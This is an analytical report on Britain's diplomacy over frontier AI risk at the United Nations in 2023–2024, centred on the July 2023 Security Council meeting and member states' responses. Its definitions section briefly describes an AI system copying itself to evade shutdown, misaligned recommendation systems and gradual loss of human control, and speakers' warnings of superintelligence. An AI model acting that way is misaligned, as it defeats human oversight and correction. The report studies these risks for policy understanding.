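# How the United Kingdom raised frontier AI risk at the United Nations, 2023–2024

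## Background: British AI policy and the three UN forums

In 2023 and 2024 the United Kingdom used the United Nations (UN) to press other governments to deal with the risks of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. James Cleverly, the Foreign Secretary, chaired the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, and Oliver Dowden, the Deputy Prime Minister, spoke about the subject in the General Assembly on 22 September. Britain then hosted the AI Safety Summit, held outside the UN, at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November. British diplomats later took part in the talks on the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology and AI that UN members adopted on 22 September 2024.

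### Frontier AI and its risks

The UK government's guidance for the summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined "frontier AI" as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced models then in existence. A program that only plays Go falls outside the definition, however well it plays. In practice the term mainly covered large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict the next word, such as the models behind ChatGPT.

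The British government's definition refers to "today's most advanced models", so its scope shifts whenever a company releases a better one, and nobody could tell from the wording which models would count a year later. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had already dismissed "frontier model" in July 2023 as "an undefinable moving-target term" that left existing models out of regulation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported. The definition then in circulation came from an industry body of four AI companies and covered only models that exceed the best existing ones. The government's version covers models that "match or exceed" them, which includes products already on the market, so that part of Strait's complaint does not apply to it.

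Misuse is harm that people do with AI on purpose, to attack, deceive or build weapons. A fraudster might use a model to imitate a manager's voice and get an employee's password. Criminals were already using AI in this way by October 2023, according to the UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI*. Officials prepared the paper for the summit, and it did not represent government policy.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. For example, a video site might set its recommendation algorithm to keep people watching, and the algorithm might steer some of them towards extremist material that nobody at the company wanted to promote. The harm would come from the system doing what its training rewarded, not from an attacker.

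Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. For example, a system might copy itself onto other computers before its operators can shut it down. The officials wrote that no system could do this at the time, although AI agents had managed some of the relevant steps in tests. They also described a slower route, in which organisations hand over one decision after another because AI is cheaper or better, until taking the decisions back would cost too much.

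These categories overlap. Misalignment could cause loss of control, and so could misuse, if someone deliberately gave a system the goal of preserving itself. Many experts thought loss of control very unlikely, and some said that discussing it distracted from present harms. Many others considered it a real possibility and feared that it could be permanent.

The government made misuse and loss of control the two main subjects of the summit, but it explained misuse better. Its guidance gave biological attacks, cyber attacks and interference with critical systems as examples of misuse. It covered loss of control in a single clause, about risks from advanced systems that people would want to be "aligned with our values and intentions", which hardly defines the term. A diplomat who wanted to know what Britain was worried about would have had to read the discussion paper, which came out only a week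 before the summit and after both UN speeches.

### From the white paper to the summit

At the start of 2023, little in British policy suggested that the UK would take AI to the Security Council. On 29 March Michelle Donelan, the Science, Innovation and Technology Secretary, presented a white paper (a formal statement of government policy) to Parliament. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) proposed leaving AI to existing regulators, such as those for data protection and financial services, which would apply five general principles. AI systems should be safe and secure, their workings should be explainable, and they should treat people fairly. Someone should be accountable for what a system does, and people it harms should be able to challenge the outcome.

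The principles would have no legal force at first. Ministers expected to later introduce a duty for regulators to have regard to them, but left open the option of not doing so if the system worked without it. They did not plan to create a new AI regulator.

In the white paper, ministers judged that specific regulatory action on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems the government later discussed as frontier AI, would be "premature" and could stifle innovation. They considered tracking the computing power that developers use for training, perhaps with a legal duty to report models above a certain size, and described alignment research as important. In a passage on the government's planned central function for monitoring risks, they gave existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, as an example of a "high impact but low probability" risk. They also noted there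 that a pro-innovation approach "involves tolerating a certain degree of risk". UNESCO, the organisation for education, science and culture, was the only UN body among the white paper's examples of multilateral work on AI.

The Foundation Model Taskforce began in the same spirit. On 24 April Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and Donelan gave it an initial £100 million. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* presented this largely as an investment in growth. The money would build "sovereign" national capability and pay for pilots in public services, and the government cited research suggesting that broad adoption of such models could triple national productivity growth. The plan also included safety, and Donelan argued that the public and business would adopt these systems only if they could trust them.

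A month later the tone had changed. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats", according to their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The following week dozens of experts warned publicly that AI could endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. On 7 June the government announced, in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, that Britain would host the first major global summit on AI safety that autumn and that the Foreign Secretary would convene a Security Council briefing on AI in July. The announcement referred to the experts' warning.

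The government's position changed between March and June. Verdict, a technology news site, wrote in 2023 of a "hasty reversal" by Sunak and linked it to talks among the G7 group of rich democracies and to the experts' statement, whose signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's Sam Altman. The dates support only part of this explanation. Sunak and the company heads had already mentioned existential threats in a joint text before the experts published their statement, so the experts cannot have introduced the idea to Downing Street, but their warning did give the government a public reason to act. The G7 leaders had discussed AI in Hiroshima shortly before the Downing Street meeting, and Sunak was hearing about the dangers directly from the people building the systems. These influences are hard to separate, and there may be no single cause.

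National advantage was also a motive. In the June announcement, the government ranked Britain third in the world in AI, argued that leaving the European Union allowed it to act more quickly, and promoted the American company Palantir's decision to make London its European base for AI development. On 12 June, Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) previewed a speech in which the Prime Minister would present Britain as a possible seat for a global regulator. The government had declined to create a national AI regulator less than three months earlier.

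The next day, the political journalist Freddie Hayward (2023) concluded in *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?* that Sunak had become more careful to acknowledge the dangers and keener to lead international cooperation, while light-touch regulation stayed in place. He also noted that Sunak now described the taskforce's £100 million as money for "cutting-edge safety research", although in April the emphasis had been on building models for economic growth. This seems right, though safety was also in the April plan, where it chiefly meant products reliable enough for people to adopt. By June, safety meant research into what the most powerful models might do.

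On 18 June the government accordingly made safety research before the summit a key focus of the taskforce and named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as its chair. The government reported in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that AI companies had already promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. On 7 September it was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report (2023), Hogarth described its mission as building a team inside government that could "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI", so that companies would not be left to assess their own systems. He recalled that when he arrived in June, the department had roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher. Eleven weeks later, by his count, the taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of experience between them. On 2 November, according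 to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the Technology Secretary established the AI Safety Institute out of the taskforce.

Regulation at home moved more slowly. On 19 September, three days before Dowden spoke in New York, ministers told Parliament that they would delay their response to the white paper consultation until they could take account of the summit (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023). By then Britain had a research team, a date for the summit and five published objectives for it, but no law written for frontier AI.

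### What each UN forum can do

The Security Council has primary responsibility for international peace and security. Five of its fifteen members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) are permanent, and each can veto a resolution. The UN Charter obliges every member state to carry out the Council's decisions, and the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force. No other UN body has comparable powers, but the Council exercises them only when it adopts a resolution. At a briefing, officials and outside experts speak and members respond, but the Council does not have to make a decision.

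The Council's presidency rotates among its members every month. The president chairs the meetings and can propose signature events on subjects of its choice. These usually come with a concept note, a short paper that sets out the theme and some questions for members. A government could therefore use the presidency to put AI on the agenda for a meeting even if it lacked the nine votes needed for a resolution on the subject. Britain held the presidency in July 2023 and not again until November 2024.

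The General Assembly includes all 193 member states. In its general debate each September, presidents, prime ministers and other senior representatives speak in turn on subjects of their choice. They seldom answer each other directly, and there is no vote at the end. The Assembly adopts resolutions at other times of the year, mostly as recommendations. The general debate gives speakers an audience of governments, including the many that have no seat on the Council and would not be invited to a small summit.

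The Global Digital Compact was a negotiated text that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had proposed as a statement of "shared principles for an open, free and secure digital future for all", for adoption at a Summit of the Future in September 2024. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recounted that the President of the General Assembly appointed Rwanda and Sweden to lead the talks in January 2023. Zambia later replaced Rwanda. The countries leading such talks write a zero draft, governments comment on it, and numbered revisions follow until all can accept the text. Because the aim is consensus, a few determined governments can hold up a sentence, and contested wording tends to become vaguer or disappear. The finished Compact is not legally binding, but diplomats will spend months on the wording of such a text because it gives governments agreed language to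 quote in later negotiations.

The main dates are as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April 2023 | The British government announces £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce |
| 24 May 2023 | Sunak and three AI company heads mention "existential threats" in a joint statement |
| 7 June 2023 | Britain announces the AI Safety Summit and the Security Council briefing |
| 18 July 2023 | Cleverly chairs the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI |
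| 7 September 2023 | The taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 22 September 2023 | Dowden addresses the General Assembly |
| 26 October 2023 | Sunak gives a speech on AI risk in London; Guterres launches the High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group on how to govern the technology |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments meet at Bletchley Park and agree the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on AI risks |
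| 21 March 2024 | The General Assembly adopts a resolution on AI that the United States had proposed |
| 1 April 2024 | Sweden and Zambia publish the zero draft of the Global Digital Compact |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Britain and South Korea co-host a second AI summit, in Seoul |
| 4 July 2024 | Labour wins the British general election, and Keir Starmer replaces Sunak the next day |
| 22 September 2024 | UN members adopt the Compact as an annex to the Pact for the Future |
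| 19 December 2024 | The Security Council holds a high-level meeting on AI under the presidency of the United States |

Both well-known British speeches came before Bletchley, when Britain was using the UN mainly to build support for the summit. In its June announcement, the government said the summit would build on discussions at the G7, the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) and the Global Partnership on AI. It mentioned the Security Council briefing separately, as another event Britain would convene. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, described the July meeting as part of a "broader campaign" by Britain and linked it to the white paper and the coming summit. The UN News headline on Dowden's September speech also referred to the summit: *World must pass 'AI stress test', UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit*.

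Britain used the UN partly to publicise the Bletchley summit, but AI also belonged on the UN's agenda in its own right. It bears on peace and security, so a Security Council meeting on it would have made sense even without a summit. By 19 September 2023 ministers were also listing the UN among the forums whose work Bletchley would extend. The order of events affected what Britain needed from each forum. In July and September 2023 it needed governments to take frontier risk seriously and to welcome the upcoming summit. When the zero draft of the Compact appeared in April 2024, the Bletchley Declaration was five months old, and British diplomats could use its agreed wording on frontier AI in the negotiations.

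## How Britain put AI before the Security Council in July 2023

### Why Britain chose AI

When Britain previously chaired the Council, in April 2022, its diplomats focused on sexual violence in war and the Covid-19 pandemic in conflict zones. For July 2023 they planned to focus on the war in Ukraine and AI. James Kariuki, Britain's deputy ambassador to the UN, explained the choice on 27 June to PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN, in *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN*. He said the presidency would deal with the greatest threats "of today and tomorrow" and that Britain wanted to "rally international cooperation around future technologies". On AI, he hoped for "a serious discussion on the opportunities and risks".

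The article's headline makes a stronger claim than Kariuki did. He described a discussion, and the only proposal for a UN watchdog in the article came from Guterres.

On 3 July, the British ambassador, Barbara Woodward, told reporters that the AI meeting would be "our signature event this month" and that a ministerial debate on sexual violence in conflict would be the second (UNifeed, *UN / UK PRESSER*, 2023). According to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Programme of Work for July*, she described humanity as standing "on the precipice of this gigantic technological leap forward" and argued that no country could manage it alone. She also said AI might help poorer countries catch up with richer ones. Asked to elaborate, she gave unregulated autonomous weapons and AI control of nuclear weapons as examples of the danger. Both concern decisions that governments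 would make about their own arsenals. The UN's summary does not record any mention of loss of control.

The Council's members had discussed related subjects before July 2023, although that month's meeting was described as the first formal one on AI. They held meetings on cybersecurity and on technology in peacekeeping in 2021, and on technology and security in May 2022. Security Council Report noted that China, with Kenya and Mexico, had also organised an informal session on emerging technologies in 2021.

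Prestige played a part, as it had in the June announcement of the summit. *UK Foreign Secretary to chair first ever UNSC session on AI* (2023), from the defence and aerospace trade body ADS, reposted much of the government's publicity for the Security Council meeting. Along with news of the meeting, it included the AI sector's contribution to the British economy (£3.7 billion) and its workforce (more than 50,000 people). In it, Chloe Smith, who was standing in for Donelan as Technology Secretary, said Britain was "at the heart of the global conversation on AI".

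### The concept note

Woodward sent Guterres the British concept note for the meeting in *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (2023). The UN issued it as document S/2023/528 on 17 July, one day before the meeting, although delegations may well have seen drafts earlier.

British officials gave opportunities and risks about equal space in the note. They suggested that AI could flag ceasefire breaches in real time, make mine clearance more accurate and let mediators consult large groups of people in local dialects. They cited Project Jetson, which the UN refugee agency uses to predict where people will flee, and a Bloomberg forecast that the generative AI market would grow from $40 billion in 2022 to $1.3 trillion by 2032.

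The part on risks opens with the document's strongest sentence, which reports a warning from many leading experts that more general AI technologies, "as yet undeveloped", could "endanger humanity". The officials did not explain how this danger would arise. They then turned to "AI frontier risks", which they defined as risks from new capabilities that the latest advances make possible. Their examples were the overlap of AI with biosecurity, cyberattacks, disinformation and the design of weapons of mass destruction. Almost all of these involve misuse, so a delegate who read the two sentences together could easily have concluded that AI would endanger humanity because bad people would use it.

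The rest of the section deals with military AI, deepfakes and the security of AI systems themselves. The officials cited a 2022 survey in which nearly half of UN peacekeepers reported that false information severely affected their work. They came closest to discussing loss of control in a passage about attackers who hijack insecure systems, where they asked designers to guard against "both unintentional and malicious acts". An unintentional act might include an AI system doing something its developers never wanted, but the officials did not develop this idea in the passage.

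The note put three guiding questions to Council members:

- How can they promote the safe and responsible development of AI to maintain peace, while using it for sustainable development?
- How can AI improve the UN's own peace and security work, and what precautions might peace operations need?
- How can the Council "better monitor and prevent" the risk that AI makes conflicts and instability worse?

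A government could have answered all three questions in full without mentioning loss of control. The third comes closest to work that only the Security Council can do, but British officials offered few ideas for it. They did not propose a text for adoption, but suggested that members could take account of AI "in relevant mandates and resolutions", and that the Council could affirm the value of international cooperation and provide "a platform for civil society experts".

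### The briefers and the running order

Two weeks before the meeting, Security Council Report's *July 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023) listed Britain's outside speakers as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Kai-Fu Lee, a co-founder of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. By 14 July the speakers were Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Woodward did not explain the change in her letter.

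Like the old list, the new one included somebody from a Western company that was building frontier models and somebody with strong ties to China's AI sector. That made diplomatic sense, since a Chinese speaker would make it harder for Beijing to dismiss the meeting as a Western exercise. Yi also had a British connection as co-director of the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance, which is how Massoud identified him in *UK's Cleverly says nations must work together on AI governance*. However, neither speaker fits the usual idea of a "civil society expert", because Clark helped to run one of the companies whose products were under discussion and Yi worked for a state academy. Britain invited no campaign group and nobody who spoke for people whom AI had already harmed.

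On a short American tour, Cleverly chaired the Council's session on Ukraine on 17 July and the AI meeting the next day, and would then fly to Colorado for the Aspen Security Forum, according to the UK government's *Foreign Secretary to focus on AI and Russia during UN presidency*. The official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), shows that he opened the AI meeting at 10.05 a.m. and drew members' attention to the concept note. Guterres spoke first, followed by Clark and Yi. Cleverly then made a statement for the United Kingdom and resumed chairing. Visiting ministers from Japan, Mozambique and the United Arab Emirates spoke next, followed by the remaining eleven members, most of them represented by their ambassadors. Woodward had replaced Cleverly in the chair by the time the Albanian ambassador spoke. Russia spoke last, and the meeting ended at 12.15 p.m.

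The Council adopted only its agenda in those two hours. It passed no resolution and issued no presidential statement, which is a text that the president reads out on behalf of the Council and that all fifteen members must accept beforehand. The lack of an outcome was not a defeat for Britain. Security Council Report had written on 2 July that it expected none, and the day before the meeting it predicted that members would disagree about whether AI belonged in the Council at all. Russia did object on those grounds, and it attacked the concept note as well. If Britain had tried for a presidential statement, it would have needed Russia's consent and might have failed publicly a few months before its summit. Britain avoided that risk, but its diplomats left the meeting with no agreed wording to quote later.

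### What Cleverly said

The government published Cleverly's speech as *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*. The text is only about 500 words long and matches the official record apart from small changes of wording. Cleverly began with the computing pioneers Alan Turing and Christopher Strachey and moved quickly to the benefits of AI. He said medical breakthroughs might be "just around the corner" and that AI could help with climate change, corruption, education and violent conflict.

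He then told members that they were there "because AI will affect the work of this Council", and briefly explained how. He said AI could "enhance or disrupt" strategic stability, which usually means that nuclear-armed states see no advantage in striking first. It also challenged assumptions about defence and deterrence, and raised moral questions about who is accountable for lethal decisions in battle. He was more definite about disinformation, saying there could "already be no doubt" that AI was changing its speed, scale and spread, with "hugely harmful consequences" for democracy. He added that states and other groups could use AI in a "reckless quest for weapons of mass destruction", though it might also help to stop proliferation.

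Cleverly gave each of these points about a sentence and explained none of them. He did not say how AI might upset deterrence, for example by shortening the time for decisions or by helping one side find the other's submarines. But the risks he chose, including disinformation and weapons proliferation, did suit the Council, which deals with threats from states and armed groups.

Cleverly next presented a British vision founded on the "irreducible principles" that AI should be open, responsible, secure and resilient. He and Donelan had presented the same principles to Parliament on 22 March in the UK government's *The UK's International Technology Strategy* (2023). They were not written specifically for AI, and the strategy also covers quantum computing, semiconductors, telecoms and engineering biology.

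| Principle | March 2023 strategy, on technology in general | Cleverly on AI, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Should "support personal freedom and democratic values" | "should support freedom and democracy" |
| Responsible | Should be "consistent with the rule of law and human rights" | "should be consistent with the rule of law and human rights" |
| Secure | Should be "secure by design so they are safe and predictable" | "should be safe and predictable by design" |
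| Resilient | Should be "reliable" and "trusted by the public" | "should be trusted by the public" |

"Safe and predictable by design" is one of the two phrases in Cleverly's speech that come closest to describing the risk of losing control of AI. It could in principle cover that risk, because a predictable AI system would not surprise the people who run it. But ministers had already applied the phrase to technology in general, two months before Sunak and the company heads wrote of "existential threats". Cleverly also went on in the same sentence to property rights, privacy and national security. In that context, the phrase sounds like ordinary advice about building secure products.

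Cleverly also said that pioneering AI companies would have to work with governments "so we can capture the gains and minimise the risks to humanity", but he did not say what those risks were. He did not describe misalignment or loss of control anywhere in the speech, and he never used the word "frontier". Dowden used much stronger language in the General Assembly in September.

The principles had another weakness: China and Russia were unlikely to unite around them, because Britain had drawn them up partly in opposition to governments like theirs. In the March strategy, ministers had described their approach as "a liberal alternative to authoritarianism". Cleverly dropped that phrase in New York, but he still demanded that AI support freedom and democracy, and then called for "global unity on essential principles". He could have used the five principles of the March white paper instead, since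 safety, transparency and accountability would have been easier for such governments to accept, at least nominally.

Cleverly then listed the organisations with which Britain wanted to work. He said British policy built on the AI for Good summit in Geneva and on the work of UNESCO, the OECD and the G20 group of large economies. He called four others "important partners": the Global Partnership on AI, the G7's Hiroshima process, the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which runs AI for Good. UNESCO and the ITU were the only UN agencies on the list. Cleverly did not mention the Global Digital Compact or the advisory board that Guterres had announced a few minutes earlier, and he did not respond to Guterres's call for a new UN body on AI. That call cannot have surprised the British, since Guterres had publicly backed an international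 AI watchdog in June, as the news report *UN Security Council to hold first talks on AI risks* (2023) noted. It seems that Britain saw the UN as one venue among several and did not want to encourage a rival centre before its own summit.

Cleverly, the Foreign Secretary, ended his speech with the summit. He argued that no country would be "untouched by AI" and that "the widest coalition of international actors" had to be involved, so Britain planned to bring world leaders together in the autumn. A problem for every country does not obviously call for a meeting in Britain, outside the UN, but Cleverly justified the choice by saying that Britain had many of the leading developers and safety researchers. He described a modest purpose for the summit, in which governments would "consider the risks of AI" and decide together how to reduce them. In that day's publicity, Smith went further and said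 she expected the summit to "agree targeted, rapid, internationally coordinated action". The publicity also placed the risks "particularly at the frontier of the technology", while Cleverly did not use the word "frontier" in his speech.

### What the invited speakers said

Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, covered misuse at more length than Cleverly and in darker terms. He said terrorists, criminals or states could use AI to cause "horrific levels of death and destruction", and that AI-enabled cyberattacks were already hitting UN peacekeeping and humanitarian operations. He also warned that some systems could create security risks "by accident" and called malfunctioning AI "another huge area of concern". The creators of generative AI, he noted, had themselves warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". Like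 the British officials in the concept note, he attributed the gravest claim to other people, but unlike them he concluded from it that governments would be "derelict" in their responsibilities to present and future generations if they failed to act.

He therefore welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity to help govern AI. It would help countries benefit from AI, reduce the risks, and run "internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". He named three possible models: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research but has no power to give orders. Governments could therefore endorse the proposal with different bodies in mind, such as an inspectorate or a panel of scientists.

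Guterres himself gave an argument against the nuclear comparison. He pointed out that AI tools can move around the world "leaving very little trace", whereas nuclear material cannot. Inspectors can track uranium by weighing it, but they could miss a model being copied to another country. He also noted that powerful models were already available to the public and that private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies. Perhaps for these reasons, he did not ask the Council to choose a design. He announced the advisory board as a first step and wanted it to report on options by the end of the year.

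He was more specific about weapons, calling for a treaty by 2026 to ban lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control, and a general principle that people must always keep control of nuclear weapons. Woodward had named both dangers on 3 July, but Cleverly referred only to "lethal decisions on the battlefield".

Clark spoke mainly about power. He told the Council that governments could not leave AI "solely to private-sector actors", because only companies had the computers, data and money to build the strongest systems. He asked members to think of AI as a kind of labour that a few firms could sell at computer speed and that would become cheaper and more capable. Whoever sells such labour gains political influence. He later posted his text as *AI Safety and Corporate Power* (Clark, 2023), with a note that even a complete solution to safety might "not mean much" if power over AI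 remained concentrated. He knew that many of his colleagues in AI safety did not share that priority.

Clark said the threat to peace came from misuse and unpredictability. His example of misuse was a system that helps people understand biology and could also help them make biological weapons. On unpredictability, he compared developers to people "building engines without understanding the science of combustion". He said that users find purposes for a system that its makers never foresaw, and that a system may show "subtle problems" after release that nobody noticed during development. His concern about unpredictability is closer to misalignment than anything in Cleverly's statement, although Clark did not suggest that people might be unable to switch such a system off.

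Clark said there were "no standards or even best practices" for testing frontier systems for discrimination, misuse or safety, so governments found it hard to hold companies to account and companies knew far more than their regulators. He wanted governments to invest in evaluation before they attempted "grand policy ideas". This suited Britain, whose taskforce had just made safety research a priority, and Clark listed the British summit among the encouraging signs, alongside policies in the European Union, China and the United States. His proposal also suited Anthropic, because a company that already tests its models has little to fear from a policy that starts with tests, but that does not make Clark wrong about the lack of standards.

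Yi Zeng, giving what he called his "personal view", issued the starkest warning of the morning. He first argued that generative AI models were information-processing tools with "no real understanding", and that people should never trust them to make life-and-death decisions or conduct diplomatic negotiations. But he thought both near-term and long-term AI "carry a risk of causing human extinction", because people had found no way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses. In the long term, he worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He said humans had given it no "practical reasons" to protect them, and that finding a solution might take decades.

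AI could understand nothing and still be deadly, and Yi linked the two ideas himself when he said that a system exploiting people's weaknesses would not know what humans, death and life mean. But he gave the Council no evidence and did not explain how extinction would come about. Three days later, Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a futures research group, wrote in *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023* that Yi had asked for strategies "to prevent human extinction from superintelligence" (Glenn, 2023). Glenn left out the odder half of Yi's claim, that near-term AI also carries this risk.

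Yi also made the most practical suggestion for the Council itself, a working group on AI for peace and security. He thought experts would find it easier to agree on scientific and technical questions and could then help Council members with their decisions. Britain held the presidency for another two weeks and had asked in its concept note how the Council could better monitor emerging risks. Cleverly spoke immediately after Yi but did not take up the suggestion.

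### Did Britain leave the warnings to its guests?

Cleverly followed three speakers who had all described the dangers more vividly than he did. Britain may have chosen to gather the governments and leave the strongest warnings to its guests, whose words it would not have to defend. The concept note gives this reading some support. In it, British officials reported the danger to humanity as the opinion of "many leading experts" and suggested that the Council give experts a platform. They could also guess what Guterres would say, since in June he had described the alarm bells over advanced AI as "deafening", a remark that the Jamaica Observer's *UN council to hold first meeting on potential threats of artificial intelligence* (2023) quoted two weeks before the meeting.

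However, no public source shows that Britain planned it this way. Clark called the invitation "a huge honor" and presented his two themes as his own view of AI, with no hint of British direction. He never mentioned extinction, so if Britain wanted a leading developer to warn of it, the plan failed. ClickOrlando ran an Associated Press report on the meeting under the headline *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (2023). The late change of speakers also makes a careful script less likely.

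A more ordinary explanation fits the evidence at least as well. The Foreign Secretary's speech reused his department's existing principles, concentrated on threats that the Council was used to discussing, and advertised the summit. The March strategy did not include loss of control, which involves no hostile state or armed group for the Council to deal with, so a Foreign Office speechwriter may have had no reason to mention it. By the time Cleverly gave the floor to the other members, a Chinese academic speaking in a personal capacity had told the Council that AI could end humanity, but no government had endorsed the warning.

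## How the other Security Council members answered

Fourteen governments spoke after Cleverly on 18 July. Nine thanked Britain for holding the meeting, but only three (China, Mozambique and Ecuador) treated loss of control or an AI catastrophe as a serious danger. None of the fourteen used the word "frontier" or mentioned the summit that Cleverly had just promoted.

These counts are based on the full statements in the UN Security Council record. The UN's same-day press summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, is a poor substitute. It drops the "if" from Mozambique's call for a treaty, presents as Russia's own opinion a list of dangers that its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, was reading from a chatbot's answer, and omits most of the argument about whether the Council should discuss AI at all. The full record also has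 a weakness, since six of the statements are translations.

### Sorting the statements

Five questions bring out the differences between the speakers:

- Does the speaker name AI escaping human control or causing a catastrophe? This counts only if the speaker treats it as a real concern. Reporting other people's fears is not enough, and neither is a danger that concerns only weapons.
- Does the speaker talk only of misuse? Here every threat to peace in the statement, military systems aside, has to come from people who use AI on purpose to do harm. Bias and unequal access to AI do not count either way, because speakers mostly treated them as questions of fairness.
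- Does the speaker raise human control only for weapons? A call for limits on lethal autonomous weapons counts, since these can attack without a person deciding.
- Does the speaker accept the Council as a forum? "Yes" means that the speaker gave the Council something to do about AI or with it. "Silent" means that the speaker neither objected nor suggested a task.
- What is the main remedy?

| State | Escape or catastrophe | Only misuse | Human control | Council as forum | Main remedy |
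|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | No | No | AI in general | Yes | Rules that many stakeholders help to write |
| Mozambique | Yes | No | AI in general | Silent | A treaty, if credible evidence of existential risk emerges |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Yes | Not raised | Silent | Common rules, but flexible ones |
| China | Yes | No | AI in general | Yes | UN guiding principles alongside national rules |
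| United States | No | Yes | Weapons only | Yes | Voluntary guidelines and a declaration on military AI |
| Brazil | No | No | Weapons only | Partly | Long-term talks in the General Assembly |
| Switzerland | No | Yes | Weapons only | Yes | A common framework that builds on existing law |
| Ghana | No | Yes | Weapons only | Partly | Principles from the whole UN membership |
| France | No | Yes | Weapons only | Silent | New standards through the UN |
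| Ecuador | Yes | No | AI in general | Yes | A legally binding international framework |
| Malta | No | No | Weapons only | Yes | A global agreement on common standards |
| Gabon | No | Yes | Not raised | Silent | A UN regulatory framework with control mechanisms |
| Albania | No | Yes | Not raised | Yes | Updated rules and clear lines of responsibility |
| Russia | No | Yes | Not raised | No | National regulation, after years of expert talks |

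Three states named loss of control or catastrophe, and eight spoke only of misuse. Japan, Brazil and Malta mentioned neither. Malta's ambassador warned of AI's "unintended consequences" without saying what they might be, and Brazil's ambassador wanted human oversight to prevent "bias and errors". Four states wanted people to control AI in general, and six raised human control only for weapons.

Some of these judgements are close. Takei Shunsuke, Japan's state minister for foreign affairs, said human beings should control AI, "not the other way around". This sounds more like a slogan than a fear of machines ruling people, because he went on to talk about rulers abusing AI and about military law. Ghana's ambassador recalled that powerful technologies can "unleash disaster of global proportions", but he had nuclear weapons and national ambition in mind. Brazil's ambassador warned that linking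 AI to nuclear weapons would put "our common future" at risk, though governments would have to choose to make that link. Albania's ambassador mentioned risks to civilisation without adopting the warning himself. Including all four states could raise the count from three to seven, still only half of the other members, while a stricter reading might exclude Ecuador and reduce it to two.

### China, Mozambique and Ecuador

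Zhang Jun, China's ambassador, came closer to describing loss of control than any other government's speaker, including Britain's. He wanted to prevent AI from "running away from us like a wild horse". Global News' *UN Security Council holds 1st meeting on AI* (2023) reports the phrase as "runaway horse". He asked governments to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that humankind can "press the pause button at critical moments".

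Zhang also called for testing throughout an AI system's life cycle and for arrangements to warn of risks and respond to them. He said leading companies should avoid developing technologies that might have serious negative consequences. British ministers could have agreed with much of this, since their taskforce was being built to test the most advanced models. But Zhang did not explain who would press the pause button, or what would happen if one country paused and its rivals carried on. He applied the pause button to AI in general, which makes it less likely that he was thinking mainly of weapons, though a sceptic could point out that he mentioned "autonomous machine killing" in the same sentence as risks beyond human control.

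Zhang also attacked Western policy. "Certain developed countries", he said, were building "exclusive small clubs" in pursuit of technological hegemony and obstructing other countries' development. He named no country, but the complaint about obstruction probably referred to American restrictions on the export of advanced chips. The complaint about clubs could easily apply to Britain too, since Cleverly had just praised the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, none of which included China. Zhang wanted the UN to coordinate the work, with developing countries fully involved and each country free to set rules that suited its own conditions. So China shared the fear that Britain would make a main subject of its summit, which Chinese officials attended, but disagreed with Britain about who should lead the response.

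Mozambique expressed the most alarm. Manuel Gonçalves, its deputy foreign minister, reported concerns that AI was advancing so quickly that "it may no longer be safely controllable", and said that this caution was warranted. He said that some models already had capabilities beyond their creators' understanding and control, with a potential for "catastrophic outcomes". He also reminded the Council of the sorcerer's apprentice, who starts a spell that he cannot stop.

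Gonçalves described AI models as "self-programming machines" in a continuous loop of self-improvement, which was not true of the models available in July 2023. He was more cautious in his proposal, saying that governments would need to negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI's use if credible evidence emerged that it posed an existential risk.

Making a treaty conditional on credible evidence of the danger makes it easier for other governments to accept, because a state that doubts the danger can agree to a treaty it never expects to need. But Gonçalves did not say what evidence would be enough or who would judge it. Treaties also take years to negotiate, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. The UN's press officers reported him as saying that credible evidence already existed and that an agreement was therefore crucial. Anyone who relied on their version would have thought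 that Britain had gained an ally for immediate action.

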